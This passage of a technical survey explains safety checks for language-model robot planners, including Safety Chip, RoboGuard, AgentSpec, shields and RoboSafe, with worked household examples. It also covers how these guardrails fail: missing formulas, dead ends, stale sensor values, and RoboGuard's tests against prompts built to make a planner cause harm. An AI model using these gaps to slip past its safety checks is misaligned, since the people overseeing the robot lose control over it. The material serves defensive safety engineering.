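The Safety Chip, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early use of such an automaton with a language model planner. It joins all the translated rules into one formula and uses the automaton to check each action as the planner adds it to the plan. An action passes if it breaks no rule and the automaton can still reach an accepting state. The planner may declare the task finished only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

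If an action fails, the module removes it from the options, a step Yang and colleagues call pruning. They expected pruning alone to help little, because the planner's probabilities would stay the same and the planner would probably propose a similar action. So a language model also receives the rules, the steps so far, the rejected action and the predicates that changed, and writes a short explanation that the module adds to the planner's prompt.

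In the worked example, a four-legged Spot robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The planner first proposes walking to the bedside table, where the book is. One rule forbids this until the robot has been to the bookshelf, so the planner sends it there first. The planner then tries to pick up the book, but the coffee machine has to be on first. After the delivery, the module rejects "done" twice, first because the robot still has to put the mail on the office table and visit the television, and then because it has been in the hallway and so still has to visit the statue. The finished plan has 18 lines, compared with six in the sample plan in the planner's prompt.

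The planner never proposed going to the hallway, but the walk from the bookshelf to the bedside table led through it. The module detected this because it also tracks predicates during an action.

The formula requires is_switchedon(coffee_machine), but the plan only contains "touch coffee_machine", after which the module lets the robot pick up the book. The system must have counted the touch as switching the machine on. That may be correct for a machine with a single button, but the automaton cannot check it. Yang and colleagues state that the module detects violations in advance, assuming the predicate values and the predicted effects are perfect.

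In tests, the Spot robot attempted each of two tasks twice, with up to ten rules. Experts had approved the formulas, and the analysis assumed no mechanical failures.

| | No rule broken | Task done |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | 100% | 98% |
| Rules only in the planner's prompt | 34% | 98% |
| Code as Policies (the model writes a Python program) | 55% | 53% |

When there were more than five rules, the planner that received the rules only in its prompt broke at least one every time. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The Safety Chip aborted, while the other two systems tried to do the task anyway and broke the rules.

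But the module can allow an action that leads the robot into a dead end. Suppose the robot switches on the microwave, walks to the hallway and then to the bedroom. The rule 3 automaton is now in "due 1", and a switch_off would still take it back to "calm", so the module allows both walks. But the robot can't switch off a microwave from the bedroom. A check of the complete list finds this problem before step 0, because the list has no switch_off in time.

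*SLoSa* (2026) trains a small language model to write safe plans and uses a program to verify them against PDDL3 constraints. The verifier first checks that the plan is executable and only then tests the safety constraints. The first failed check determines the verdict. If a plan heats a cup and a fork together in a microwave and then tries to take the cup out through the closed door, the verifier labels it "not executable" without testing whether heating the fork is safe. If the planner fixes the door error and resubmits the plan, the verifier will then test the safety constraints. But counting only the plans labelled as safety violations underestimates the number of dangerous plans, because a robot without the check would have heated the fork before it reached the closed door.

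### RoboGuard

The Safety Chip needs people who know the building, since its rules mention a particular hallway and bookshelf. RoboGuard instead starts from general rules and uses a language model to apply them to each scene. Ravichandran and colleagues presented it in 2025 and published a revised version in 2026.

Before the robot starts work, the developer supplies a description of the robot and the safety rules, which typically prohibit things like harming people or blocking emergency exits. During operation, a second language model, which the paper calls the root-of-trust model, receives the rules, the robot description and the current scene graph. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in this place, then writes the result in temporal logic. This model never receives the user's instructions, but someone who can change the scene graph could still influence it.

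For the cup, this step might look as follows:

```
rule          Do not expose anyone to burns.

scene graph   microwave            in  kitchen
              daughter, aged 4     in  living_room
              grandfather          in  study

formula       always ( carrying_hot_open_drink →
                       ¬goto(living_room) )
```

The rule mentions neither drinks nor children, so the model has to infer that a hot open drink can burn somebody, that a four-year-old is at particular risk, and that the living room is therefore off limits while the robot is carrying the drink. If the daughter moves to the study, the formula becomes out of date. RoboGuard runs in the robot's control loop and repeatedly reasons over the scene graph, so it can generate a new formula once the graph shows the move.

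The next stage uses no language model. In outline, it works like this:

```
1   Join the formulas for this scene:
        safe  =  f₁ ∧ f₂ ∧ … ∧ fₙ

2   Can the robot carry out the proposed plan
    without breaking "safe"?
        yes  →  return the whole plan
        no   →  return "safe" alone, without the plan
```

Ravichandran and colleagues call this stage control synthesis. Synthesis means finding a sequence of actions that satisfies a formula, whereas checking only tests whether an existing sequence does. Tůmová and colleagues explain the standard method. A program pairs every world state with every automaton state and connects one pair to another only if an action leads from the first world state to the second and the automaton makes the matching move. It then searches this network for a path that the automaton accepts. For instance, from "fork inside, microwave off, rule kept",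 switch_on leads only to a pair with "broken", so the search must use a different action.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, using prompts designed to make the planner cause harm. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from over 92% to below 3%, and the paper reports no loss of performance on safe plans. RoboGuard also remained effective against attacks adapted to it, and the second model's step-by-step reasoning improved the results.

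The main overhead is the additional language model, which has to reason about the rules whenever the scene changes. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the system as resource-efficient.

The 92% figure comes from a planner under deliberate attack, so we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary family's requests lead to a dangerous plan. The result below 3% is also specific to these attacks and rules, and RoboGuard did much worse on the commands in Obi and colleagues' benchmark.

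### What the guarantee covers

RoboGuard guarantees that the predicted trace of any plan it returns satisfies the formula "safe". Whether that formula is right for the room depends on the language model that wrote it.

The automaton can work correctly and still produce a bad result if a formula is missing or wrong. Suppose the scene graph lists an emergency exit only as door_3. The label doesn't show that the door is an exit, so the model writes no formula to keep it clear, and the algorithm approves a plan that parks the robot in front of it. Or suppose the model writes a formula that bans hot drinks from any room with a person in it. The algorithm enforces this formula as reliably as any other, and the grandfather gets no coffee. Most of the unsafe plans that got through in the tests probably have causes like the missing door formula, since a correct automaton doesn't let through a plan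 that breaks the formula it checks.

Contradictory conditions in the formula are easier to find than missing ones. If two conditions contradict each other, no plan can satisfy both, and people would notice that the robot refuses everything. A program can also detect the contradiction by searching the automaton for any accepted trace. A missing condition does not cause such refusals, and if the model writes no formula for a scene, every plan passes.

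Expert review brought the Safety Chip to 100%, but it is hard to add to RoboGuard, which writes new formulas whenever the scene changes. Nobody can read them all before the robot moves. A developer could review a sample afterwards. Alternatively, the developer could write the formulas for known hazards by hand and let the model add others but not change these, so that a model failure could not remove the most important rules.

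Hamed Hassani, one of RoboGuard's developers, warns in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". The article reports on a paper by RoboGuard's developers and others, which recommends checks at several stages, explicit rules in the planner's prompt, and training data about safety.

### All of the plan or none of it

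According to its project page, RoboGuard is also supposed to synthesize a safe plan that "maximally follows user preferences" when the user's plan conflicts with the safety formula. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that RoboGuard changes unsafe plans minimally and preserves their objectives.

The algorithm printed in the paper does less than this, because it has only the two outcomes shown above. For example, the instruction might be "Heat the cup, bring it to my daughter and then close the kitchen window", where the daughter is small and the cup has no lid. Only bringing her the cup is dangerous, so a minimal change would still heat the cup and close the window. The printed algorithm drops all three parts and returns the safety formula, which the robot can satisfy by standing still.

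The method of Tůmová and colleagues, which RoboGuard simplifies, can keep part of a plan. It gives each formula a reward and searches for the trace with the highest total. If each reward is larger than all the lower ones together, no number of minor goals can outweigh a more important one:

| Formula | Reward | Plan as requested | Without the delivery | With a lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open hot drink within a small child's reach | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
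| Eventually the cup is hot | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eventually the daughter has the cup | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Eventually the kitchen window is closed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 13 | 15 |

If the kitchen has a lid and the robot has a skill for putting it on, the search finds the last column by itself. Without a lid, the best it finds is 13.

However, a plan gets a formula's reward only if its trace satisfies the whole formula. If a program turned the user's instruction into a single formula, "the cup is hot, then the daughter has it, then the window is closed", a plan that left out the delivery would get no reward. Closing the window would then score no higher than doing nothing, which is close to RoboGuard's two outcomes. To keep part of a plan, somebody has to split it into separate goals and rank them. The search also needs a model of everything the robot could do, not only of the proposed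 steps.

Dropping the whole plan makes sense when an attacker wrote the instruction, because the harmless-looking steps may be preparation for the harmful one. But it is a nuisance for an honest user. The Safety Chip and SafeGate avoid much of this nuisance without any rewards, because they send the violation back to the planner, which can then revise the plan to use the lid.

### Changes after approval

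A check of the predicted trace can't account for what people do after approval, such as dropping a fork into the cup. Rules that somebody writes before seeing the place have the same problem. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with a system called CORE, which has no map and no list of local rules. While the robot drives, a vision-language model looks at the camera images and marks regions as safe or unsafe, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between two traffic cones. A program then keeps the robot out of the unsafe regions. In 30 trials in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, the robot's normal controller headed for a danger that plain obstacle avoidance would not prevent. CORE prevented the danger in 28 trials, compared with 5 for a version in which a language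 model wrote the rules before deployment.

This test did not include RoboGuard, which at least reads the current scene graph. But a scene graph contains only what someone chose to represent, so it might list every cone without recording that a row of cones closes off the area behind it.

### The path between two steps

Symbolic plans also leave out most of the movement. The planner treats goto(daughter) as a single step, so the check evaluates rule 2 only in the state before it, with the robot in the kitchen, and the state after it, with the robot next to the daughter. Suppose the daughter is nineteen and may have the cup, but her little brother is sitting in the hallway. The robot carries the hot cup within his reach between the two states, yet the plan passes because the formula is true in both.

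The Safety Chip covers part of this gap by tracking predicates during a walk, as it did with the hallway. This requires information about which places the route passes through.

*EvoPlan* (2026) checks the robot's route as well as the symbolic plan. A language model proposes a plan in PDDL, and VAL, a standard program for checking such plans, tests whether it is valid at the symbolic level. A motion planner then produces a list of waypoints for each step. The system tests these against a formula in signal temporal logic, which makes statements about measured quantities over time. For the cup, such a formula might be "while the robot carries a hot open drink, its distance from any child is always more than one metre". If a route fails, the system reports the failure to the language model, which changes the plan. The system tests each route again just before the robot follows it and keeps monitoring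 during the movement. The system ran in a simulator and on a Jackal robot.

In EvoPlan, a program derives a single formula for the robot's movement from demonstrations rather than from a safety rule, so the formula describes how the robot moved in those demonstrations. If none of them included a child and a hot drink, the formula gives the robot no basis for treating a child differently from a chair.

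## Checking and correcting each action just before it runs

Checking a whole plan in advance misses anything that changes after approval, and some planners never write a whole plan to check. Checking each action just before it runs handles both cases, provided the check is fast and its record of the world is up to date.

### Rules with a trigger

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small rule language for such checks. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, some predicates and a response. Rule 1 for the cup could look like this:

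```
rule @metal_in_microwave
trigger
    switch_on
check
    target_is_microwave
    metal_inside
enforce
    stop
end
```

Before the robot executes switch_on, the program evaluates both predicates. If both are true, the program carries out the response. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. As with the Python function for this rule, the microwave can start if an unknown value counts as false. The designer can prevent this by replacing metal_inside with !known_metal_free, where "!" means "not".

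AgentSpec has four responses to an action that would break a rule. "Stop" ends the task, "user_inspection" asks the user whether to continue, and "invoke_action" runs an action that the designer chose in advance. The fourth, "llm_self_examine", tells the language model which rule it is about to break and lets it propose something else. LabGuard, by Yang and colleagues, also intervenes just before an action runs, for example by blocking a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach.

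Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on SafeAgentBench, a collection of dangerous household instructions with harmless counterparts. Without rules, the agent carried out 28.57% of the instructions that risked a fire and 78.57% of those that risked breaking something. With 12 rules written by hand, it carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

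A single rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. It allows the robot to pour only onto items on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This protects a laptop even if nobody thought of laptops, but it also wrongly blocks pouring onto any harmless target missing from the list.

The researchers developed the rules on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, but both sets contain the same kinds of hazard. The zeros show that the language can express these hazards and that the program enforces the rules, but not how many other hazards in a real kitchen the 12 rules would miss.

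OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, also wrote rules from ten safety guidelines. The paper reports 95.56% both as the share of dangerous cases these rules stopped and as their precision, with a recall of 70.96%. The share of dangerous cases stopped is normally what "recall" means, so the figures contradict each other. The rules may have missed one hazard in twenty or three in ten. One of them banned pouring altogether, which rules out watering a plant, and another let the robot heat a kettle full of wine. (*AutoSpec* (2026) describes a way to revise such rules automatically.)

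Evaluating the predicates took 1.11 milliseconds on average, compared with 9.82 seconds for the agent's whole run. But these predicates are functions that read the instruction and the record of actions. The check will take much longer if a vision model has to look for metal first.

### Why testing only the next action can fail

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that monitors such as AgentSpec guarantee safety only for one step or a short horizon.

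The robot has speed levels from 0 to 15 and can slow down by at most 4 levels per step. Whenever the floor is slippery, the robot must be at level 3 or below. At each step, a sensor first reports the state of the floor, and the robot then sets its speed for that step.

| Step | Floor | Lowest speed the robot can reach | Speed | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dry | – | 12 | Kept |
| 1 | Slippery | 8 | 8 | Broken |
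| 2 | Slippery | 4 | 4 | Broken |
| 3 | Slippery | 0 | 3 | Kept |

A one-step check allows level 12 at step 0, because the rule doesn't limit the speed on a dry floor. At step 1 the check detects the problem, but every speed the robot can reach breaks the rule. Blocking the action doesn't help either, since the robot can't stop within one step.

If the floor may turn slippery at any step, the robot must never exceed level 7, because it can drop from level 7 to 3 in one step, but from level 8 only to 4.

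### Computing a shield as a game

A shield applies this reasoning to every situation in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the system chooses the next action. The environment wins if it can force a violation. A robot that can avoid violations on the worst possible floor is safe on any other, so the method also works for real floors, which are not opponents.

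Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish unsafe states, in which a violation has occurred, from dangerous ones, in which the environment can force a violation later. A program finds the dangerous states by working backwards:

```
Start     unsafe:     the floor is slippery and the speed is above 3

Round 1   dangerous:  speeds 8 to 15, because the floor can turn
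                      slippery and the robot can't get to 3 in time

Round 2   nothing new: from speeds 0 to 7, the robot can always
                      choose a speed that is safe now and leaves
                      it at 7 or below
```

The search ends when a round adds nothing. Speeds 0 to 7 form the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that keep the robot in that region. The shield permits levels up to 7 on a dry floor and up to 3 on a slippery floor.

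If the planner proposes level 12 on a dry floor, the shield can replace it with 7, the nearest permitted level. Könighofer and colleagues call this post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the planner receives the list of permitted actions first and chooses from it. A language model planner could get the list in its prompt, or a program could set the probability of all other actions to zero, as SELP does.

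The choice of replacement action can also affect whether another correction is needed later. In an example from *Shield Synthesis* (2015), the shield corrects a faulty output for two traffic lights by making both red. Making one red and the other green would also have been permissible, but it would have forced a second correction one step later.

Planning for the worst floor makes the robot slow, even in a house where nobody spills anything. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk instead. Suppose the floor is slippery at 1% of steps, independently of earlier steps. If the robot moves at level 12 for one step and then brakes as hard as it can, it is too fast for a slippery floor at the next two steps, so the risk is about 2%. If it stays at level 12 for 100 steps, the risk over the following 100 steps is at least 63%. Because these small risks add up, the shield needs to limit the total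 risk over a whole period.

Pro2Guard, from the AgentSpec group, takes a similar approach with language model agents. According to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), it models the agent's behaviour as probabilities of moving between states. It uses these to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state, so it can intervene before a violation.

### When no shield exists

A specification is unrealizable if the environment can force a violation whatever the robot does. This can happen even if every rule seems sensible on its own. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot must go at level 10 or above whenever somebody calls for emergency help. If somebody calls while the floor is dry and the floor is slippery at the next step, the robot can get no lower than level 6, which breaks the rule about slippery floors.

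Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, developed a method that finds short explanations of this kind. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system responds with a whole number y:

```
If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
If x is 2 or more, y must be below x at the same step.
```

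The environment wins by choosing x = 1 and then x = 2, because the second y must then be above 1 and below 2, and no whole number is. A solver finds these two moves by searching for values of x for which every choice of y breaks a rule within two steps. The two moves are much easier to understand than the environment's full strategy. However, a two-step search misses conflicts that take three steps, and sequences fixed in advance can miss conflicts in which the environment has to react to the system.

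Rule 2 for the cup may well be unrealizable, because a four-year-old can run up to a robot that is holding an open hot drink. If she is faster than the robot, no movement can keep the cup out of her reach. The designer could weaken the rule so that it forbids the robot only from approaching her. A better solution is to put a microwave-safe lid on the cup before heating it, since the drink is then never both hot and uncovered.

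Another solution is to assume the environment can do less. If the robot always learns one step in advance that the floor will be slippery, it can safely go up to level 11, because it has two steps to slow down. But the guarantee depends on that warning. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees always depend on its model of the world.

### SafeTap

Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, a paper from the 2026 KR conference, put a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. A person or a planning model gives a command in words, such as "Trot slowly and turn left." Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into 17 bits, and another 20 bits describe the surroundings:

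| Action | Bits | Surroundings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain: flat, rocky, slippery or soft | 2 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope | 5 |
| Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop | 2 | Distance to an obstacle | 4 |
| Speed, from 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind | 4 |
| Turn left or right | 1 | Battery | 4 |
| Crouch | 1 | Outside disturbance | 1 |
| Jump | 1 | | |

With a fixed number of bits there are only finitely many combinations, so a program can in principle always decide whether a shield exists. The designer can still write rules about numbers instead of single bits:

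```
always ( terrain = slippery  →  speed ≤ 3 )
always ( slope > 8           →  gait ≠ gallop )
always ( battery < 2         →  jump = 0 )
```

The specification can also include assumptions about the surroundings, for instance that the slope changes by at most 2 per step.

A tool called ShieldBit computes the shield before the robot starts and stores it as a state machine. Its states record the history that the rules depend on, such as how long the robot has been slipping. At each step, a program looks up the current state, the surroundings and the proposed action. If the action would break the specification, a precomputed function supplies a replacement. A second instance of Claude explains the correction in words, and the planning model can use this explanation for its next command.

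Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four kinds of robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. They counted these violations:

| Source of the commands | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A planning model | 560 | 0 |
| A planning model that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

The method guarantees zero violations if the software works and the simulator behaves like the shield's model, so the zeros are evidence that the implementation is correct, but not that the rules are sufficient. The results without the shield are more informative. Explanations reduced the planner's violations by about a third, so telling a model about the rules helps but doesn't replace enforcing them. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, explanations cut repeated unsafe proposals from an average of 42 to 17.

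In a test with strange commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield prevented all violations, but the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The shield intervened at an average rate of 7.05%. If this means 7.05% of steps, it made about 70 corrections per run, although the robots without a shield had fewer than one violation per run. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps it counts several bad steps in a row as one violation, or perhaps the shield corrects much more than necessary. The paper also doesn't report whether the robots completed any tasks.

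The shield took 0.095 milliseconds per step, which is plausible for a table lookup and well within the 20 milliseconds available to a robot that takes 50 steps per second. The 3.58 milliseconds reported for the language model's translation is implausibly short, since a call to a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally takes far longer. The figure probably doesn't describe a new call at every step.

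None of the printed rules limits how quickly the robot can change speed. They allow it to go at level 15 on a dry floor and switch to level 3 as soon as the floor is slippery. The new command would satisfy the rule while a real robot was still slowing down. A designer has to add the braking limit to get the behaviour of the invented robot above.

All tests took place in simulation. Rodríguez and Sánchez name sensor noise, the coarse steps of the encoding and the contact between feet and ground as problems for a real robot. The encoding also has no bits for people or hot drinks, so this shield couldn't enforce rule 2.

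### From symbols to continuous movement

An arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and a table of every position would be far too large. Engineers can use a control barrier function instead. This is a formula h that gives a positive number when the robot is in a safe position, zero at the boundary and a negative number beyond it. The filter permits a movement only if:

```
rate of change of h  ≥  −α · h
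```

Suppose h is the distance in metres between the cup and a keep-out zone around a child standing still, and α is 2 per second. At half a metre from the zone, the cup may approach at up to 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres and to zero at the boundary. If the planner or a trained model proposes a faster approach, the filter searches for the permitted movement closest to the proposed one.

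The zone itself can come from a symbolic check. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that carries a cup of water near a laptop. A language model returns three constraints, and a program converts them for the filter:

| Constraint | What the filter receives |
|---|---|
| (laptop, above) | A keep-out zone that extends from the laptop up to the top of the workspace |
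| (laptop, caution) | A slower permitted approach to this zone |
| constrained rotation | A limit on tilting the gripper |

If the robot is carrying a dry sponge, it is allowed to move over the laptop. The researchers demonstrated this on a real robot in a kitchen, with both a human operator and a trained model proposing the movements. For the hot drink, the symbolic check could send the filter a no-go zone around the child and an instruction to keep the cup upright, then remove the zone once the drink has cooled. If the check wrongly has hot(cup) as false, the filter gets no zone and the robot may carry the hot cup up to the child.

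*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a trained filter that takes the constraint in words. In its tests, the filter treated hazardous and harmless objects differently instead of avoiding everything. But it has no explicit condition to inspect, like the trained gates in LEASH.

A filter can also work with reachable sets, which contain every state the robot could be in after a command. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use a condition of this kind for their shields:

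```
permit u  only if  f(x, u, w) ∈ S  for every w in W
```

Here x is the current state, u is the command, and W is the set of possible disturbances, such as a push or a child's next step. The function f gives the next state, and S contains the states from which the robot can stay safe. For the invented robot, S was the set of speeds from 0 to 7.

Suppose the robot drives towards a child at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It takes half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. If the child walks towards it at 1 metre per second, she covers another 50 centimetres in that time. To stop at least a metre from her, the robot must start braking by the time she is 1.75 metres away.

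Computing S for all future steps takes time, so some systems look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Corsi and colleagues note that their guarantee then covers only those steps. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that recent systems apply reachability analysis to whole plans and reject any plan that would take the robot outside a precomputed safe set.

The set S also changes when the symbolic check passes down a new rule. If a new keep-out zone includes the gripper's current position, the robot starts outside S. Corsi and colleagues prepare one shield per rule in advance and combine the relevant ones while the robot is moving. They keep the old shield in force until the new one covers the robot's current state. For a robot in unknown territory, they also treat everything it can't see as unsafe, so it never moves too fast to stop within the area it can see.

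### How well a motion filter worked

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a barrier filter to π₀.₅, an end-to-end model for robot arms. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from a sixth ellipsoid around the hazard. If it guarded only the gripper, the forearm could knock over a glass while the gripper reached for a plate.

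In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% of runs to 27.27%. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

More than a quarter of the simulated runs still ended in a collision, even though a barrier function can guarantee safety in theory. The guarantee holds only if the hazard stays still, positions and shapes are known exactly, the arm starts in a safe state, and a permitted movement exists at every moment. In these tests, a camera estimated the hazard's shape, the hazard usually moved, and the filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm. If the filter finds no permitted movement, it logs the problem and lets the arm carry out the original command. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as a measured result rather than a proven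 one.

### Choosing a response

After a check fails, the system can block the action, modify it, substitute another action or ask a person. Suppose the robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the table when a child walks into its path:

| Response | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stands still with the pan | The child keeps coming and touches it |
| Modify | Slows down and goes around her | There isn't enough room |
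| Substitute | Puts the pan back on the stove | Something else is now on the stove, or the child is in the way |
| Ask | Waits for a parent's answer | The child reaches the pan before the parent answers |

Blocking an action is the right default only if the robot can safely stay as it is. Rule 1 meets this condition, because a microwave that never starts harms nobody. But if the program ends the task while the microwave is running, the microwave stays on. The designer should therefore exempt switch_off from general stops, or make it the substitute action.

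Driving has the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' tests, o1 wrote a rule that made a car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The hand-written rule specified distances for following, giving way and overtaking, so the car could react earlier and more smoothly.

Asking a person suits decisions that can wait, such as whether a guest may have the last of the milk. For urgent decisions, the designer also has to specify what the robot does while it waits for an answer. If the check blocks an action, the planner may find another way to do the task, but if the check replaces the action, the replacement has to be ready at once.

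For the pan, the designer can make sure a replacement action is available by adding a rule that whenever the robot holds something hot, it must be able to reach, within two steps, a free, heatproof surface that children can't reach. A shield computed with this rule would not let the robot pick up the pan unless such a surface was available. The shield would then block the robot at the stove, where stopping is harmless, rather than halfway to the table. The shield's model has to include people who might take up that surface or stand in front of it. If they can do so at any time, the new rule may be unrealizable too.

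### Delay between the check and the movement

Every check uses information that is at least slightly old. The robot last sees the inside of the microwave clearly before it closes the door. If it then turns away to fetch a lid, a child could put a fork in, and the stored value would be out of date when switch_on runs. As with hot(cup), the designer could make the value expire, here whenever the robot loses sight of the door, so that the robot has to open the microwave and look again.

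End-to-end models add a delay of their own. In Agarwal's setup, the model returns ten movements per call, and the robot carries out about 20 per second. Even the faster version of the model takes 177 milliseconds per call, so the tenth movement can be based on an image that is more than 600 milliseconds old. The filter takes 2.2 milliseconds and tests each movement against the arm's current position just before the robot carries it out.

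The filter's estimate of the hazard is less current because it updates only every fifth movement, or about every quarter of a second. In the simulation, a hazard travelled at 5 centimetres per second, so it moved just over a centimetre between updates. A child walking at 1 metre per second would move 25 centimetres in the same time.

A shield can account for a known delay in its observations. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for a worst-case delay of several steps. Such a shield uses the last state it received and the actions the robot has chosen since then to determine every state the robot and its surroundings could be in now. It permits only actions that are safe in all of those states.

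If the invented robot learns about the floor one step late, after setting its speed, it must assume that the floor is already slippery. This lowers its highest safe speed from 7 to 3.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, using time steps of half a second. A pedestrian could move one metre per step, so with a delay of three steps she might be three metres closer than in the last observation. As the delay increased, the shield braked earlier. It also often braked for dangers that never materialised. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps, but this computation is done before the car starts.

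The car never violated the safety rule in these tests, but it occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounded positions and speeds to fixed steps. Designers therefore need a fallback even for a shield with a safety proof.

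## Using what happens during execution to replan or stop

The right fallback depends on what went wrong. If a check refused switch_on(microwave) because there was a fork inside, nothing has moved yet, and the planner can propose something else. If the gripper slipped off the cup, coffee may have spilled on the counter. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gave the planner reports of success or failure, scene descriptions and people's answers, all in words, so that it could retry, replan or ask.

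### Four kinds of feedback

| What happened | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A check refused the action | switch_on(microwave) with a fork inside | Give the planner the reason and let it change the plan |
| The action failed | The gripper closes beside the cup | Look again, then retry a few times or try another way |
| The action succeeded with an unexpected result | The robot lifts the cup and the lid slides off | Update the world state and recheck the rest of the plan |
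| An obligation is outstanding | The microwave is running and must be off by step 7 | Fulfil the obligation before its deadline |

The planner should receive different messages for refused actions and failed ones. If it gets "action not possible" for both, it may treat a refused switch_on for a microwave as a stuck button and try again. If the message says there is a metal fork inside, the planner can take it out.

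A program can recognise a failed action by comparing the action's listed effects with the newly perceived world state. After pick(cup), for example, holding(cup) should be true. This check can miss unexpected side effects because the listed effect still comes true. If the lid slides off during the pick, holding(cup) is true as planned, but covered(cup) has become false, and the robot is no longer allowed to take the drink to a small child. The program therefore has to compare the whole world state with the predicted one.

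Some failures produce no feedback. If a lid falls off a cup and the camera doesn't see it, the system still has the cup recorded as covered, and every later check passes. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls such cases silent failures, in which the system approves an action that is unsafe in the real scene, or approves it on insufficient evidence, while the software keeps running normally.

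An outstanding obligation can accompany any of the other three, and it also matters when the planner declares the task finished. A check that runs only before actions cannot detect that the microwave is still on if no further action follows. The Safety Chip handles this by rejecting "done" while a rule still requires something.

### Looking back over the trace

*RoboSafe* (2025), a paper from December 2025, describes a guardrail that keeps track of such obligations. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the instruction and derives rules about order from it. There are three types:

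| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | An earlier action must have taken place | Take the fork out before switching the microwave on |
| Obligation | A second action must follow within a set number of steps | Switch the stove off within two steps |
| Adjacency | A second action must follow immediately | Close the fridge right after taking out the milk |

Every rule has a type, a trigger, a response and a step window. The switch-off rule for the cup would look like this:

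```
type       obligation
trigger    switch_on(microwave)
response   switch_off(microwave)
window     2
```

The window is 2 even though the rule allows three steps. RoboSafe gives adjacency rules a window of 0, so the number apparently counts the actions that may come between the trigger and the response. If the designer entered 3, the microwave could run one step too long.

Suppose the planner decides to fetch a lid while the cup is heating:

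| Step | Planner proposes | Result of the check | Robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | switch_on(microwave) | Allowed; switch_off is due by step 7 | switch_on(microwave) |
| 5 | wait | Allowed | wait |
| 6 | wait | Allowed | wait |
| 7 | goto(shelf) | Violation: this is the last step for switch_off | switch_off(microwave) |
| 8 | goto(shelf) | Allowed | goto(shelf) |

Walking to the shelf is harmless in itself, so a check that used only the current scene would allow it at step 7. RoboSafe compares the proposed action with the recent ones, inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. The paper calls this replanning, although most of the plan stays the same.

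The repair works because the robot is still at the microwave. If it had left for the shelf at step 6, which the check allows, it could not have got back in time. This is the same kind of dead end as with the Safety Chip. A designer could prevent it by adding a guard that keeps the robot at the microwave while the microwave is running.

The instruction "Heat this cup in the microwave and bring it to my daughter" doesn't mention switching anything off, so Gemini has to infer that obligation. If it doesn't, the backward check can't enforce it.

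### Looking ahead with stored cases

RoboSafe also checks whether the next action is dangerous in the current scene. The vision-language model lists the visible objects with their states and materials. A program then searches a memory of earlier cases. Each case contains a situation, an action, an explanation of the risk, some Python predicates and a label of "benign" or "risky". The memory starts with eight cases that a language model generated from examples in SafeAgentBench, the collection of household instructions on which Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec.

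To find relevant cases, the program turns the texts into embeddings and compares them:

```
score  =  weight × ( 0.6 × similarity of the actions
                   + 0.4 × similarity of the situations )
```

The weight is inversely proportional to how common the case's label is, so that the many benign cases don't crowd out the risky ones. Suppose the memory has grown to 30 benign and 10 risky cases, which gives a risky case three times the weight of a benign one. The robot is about to switch on a microwave with a fork in it, and the similarities below are invented:

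| Stored case | Label | Actions | Situations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
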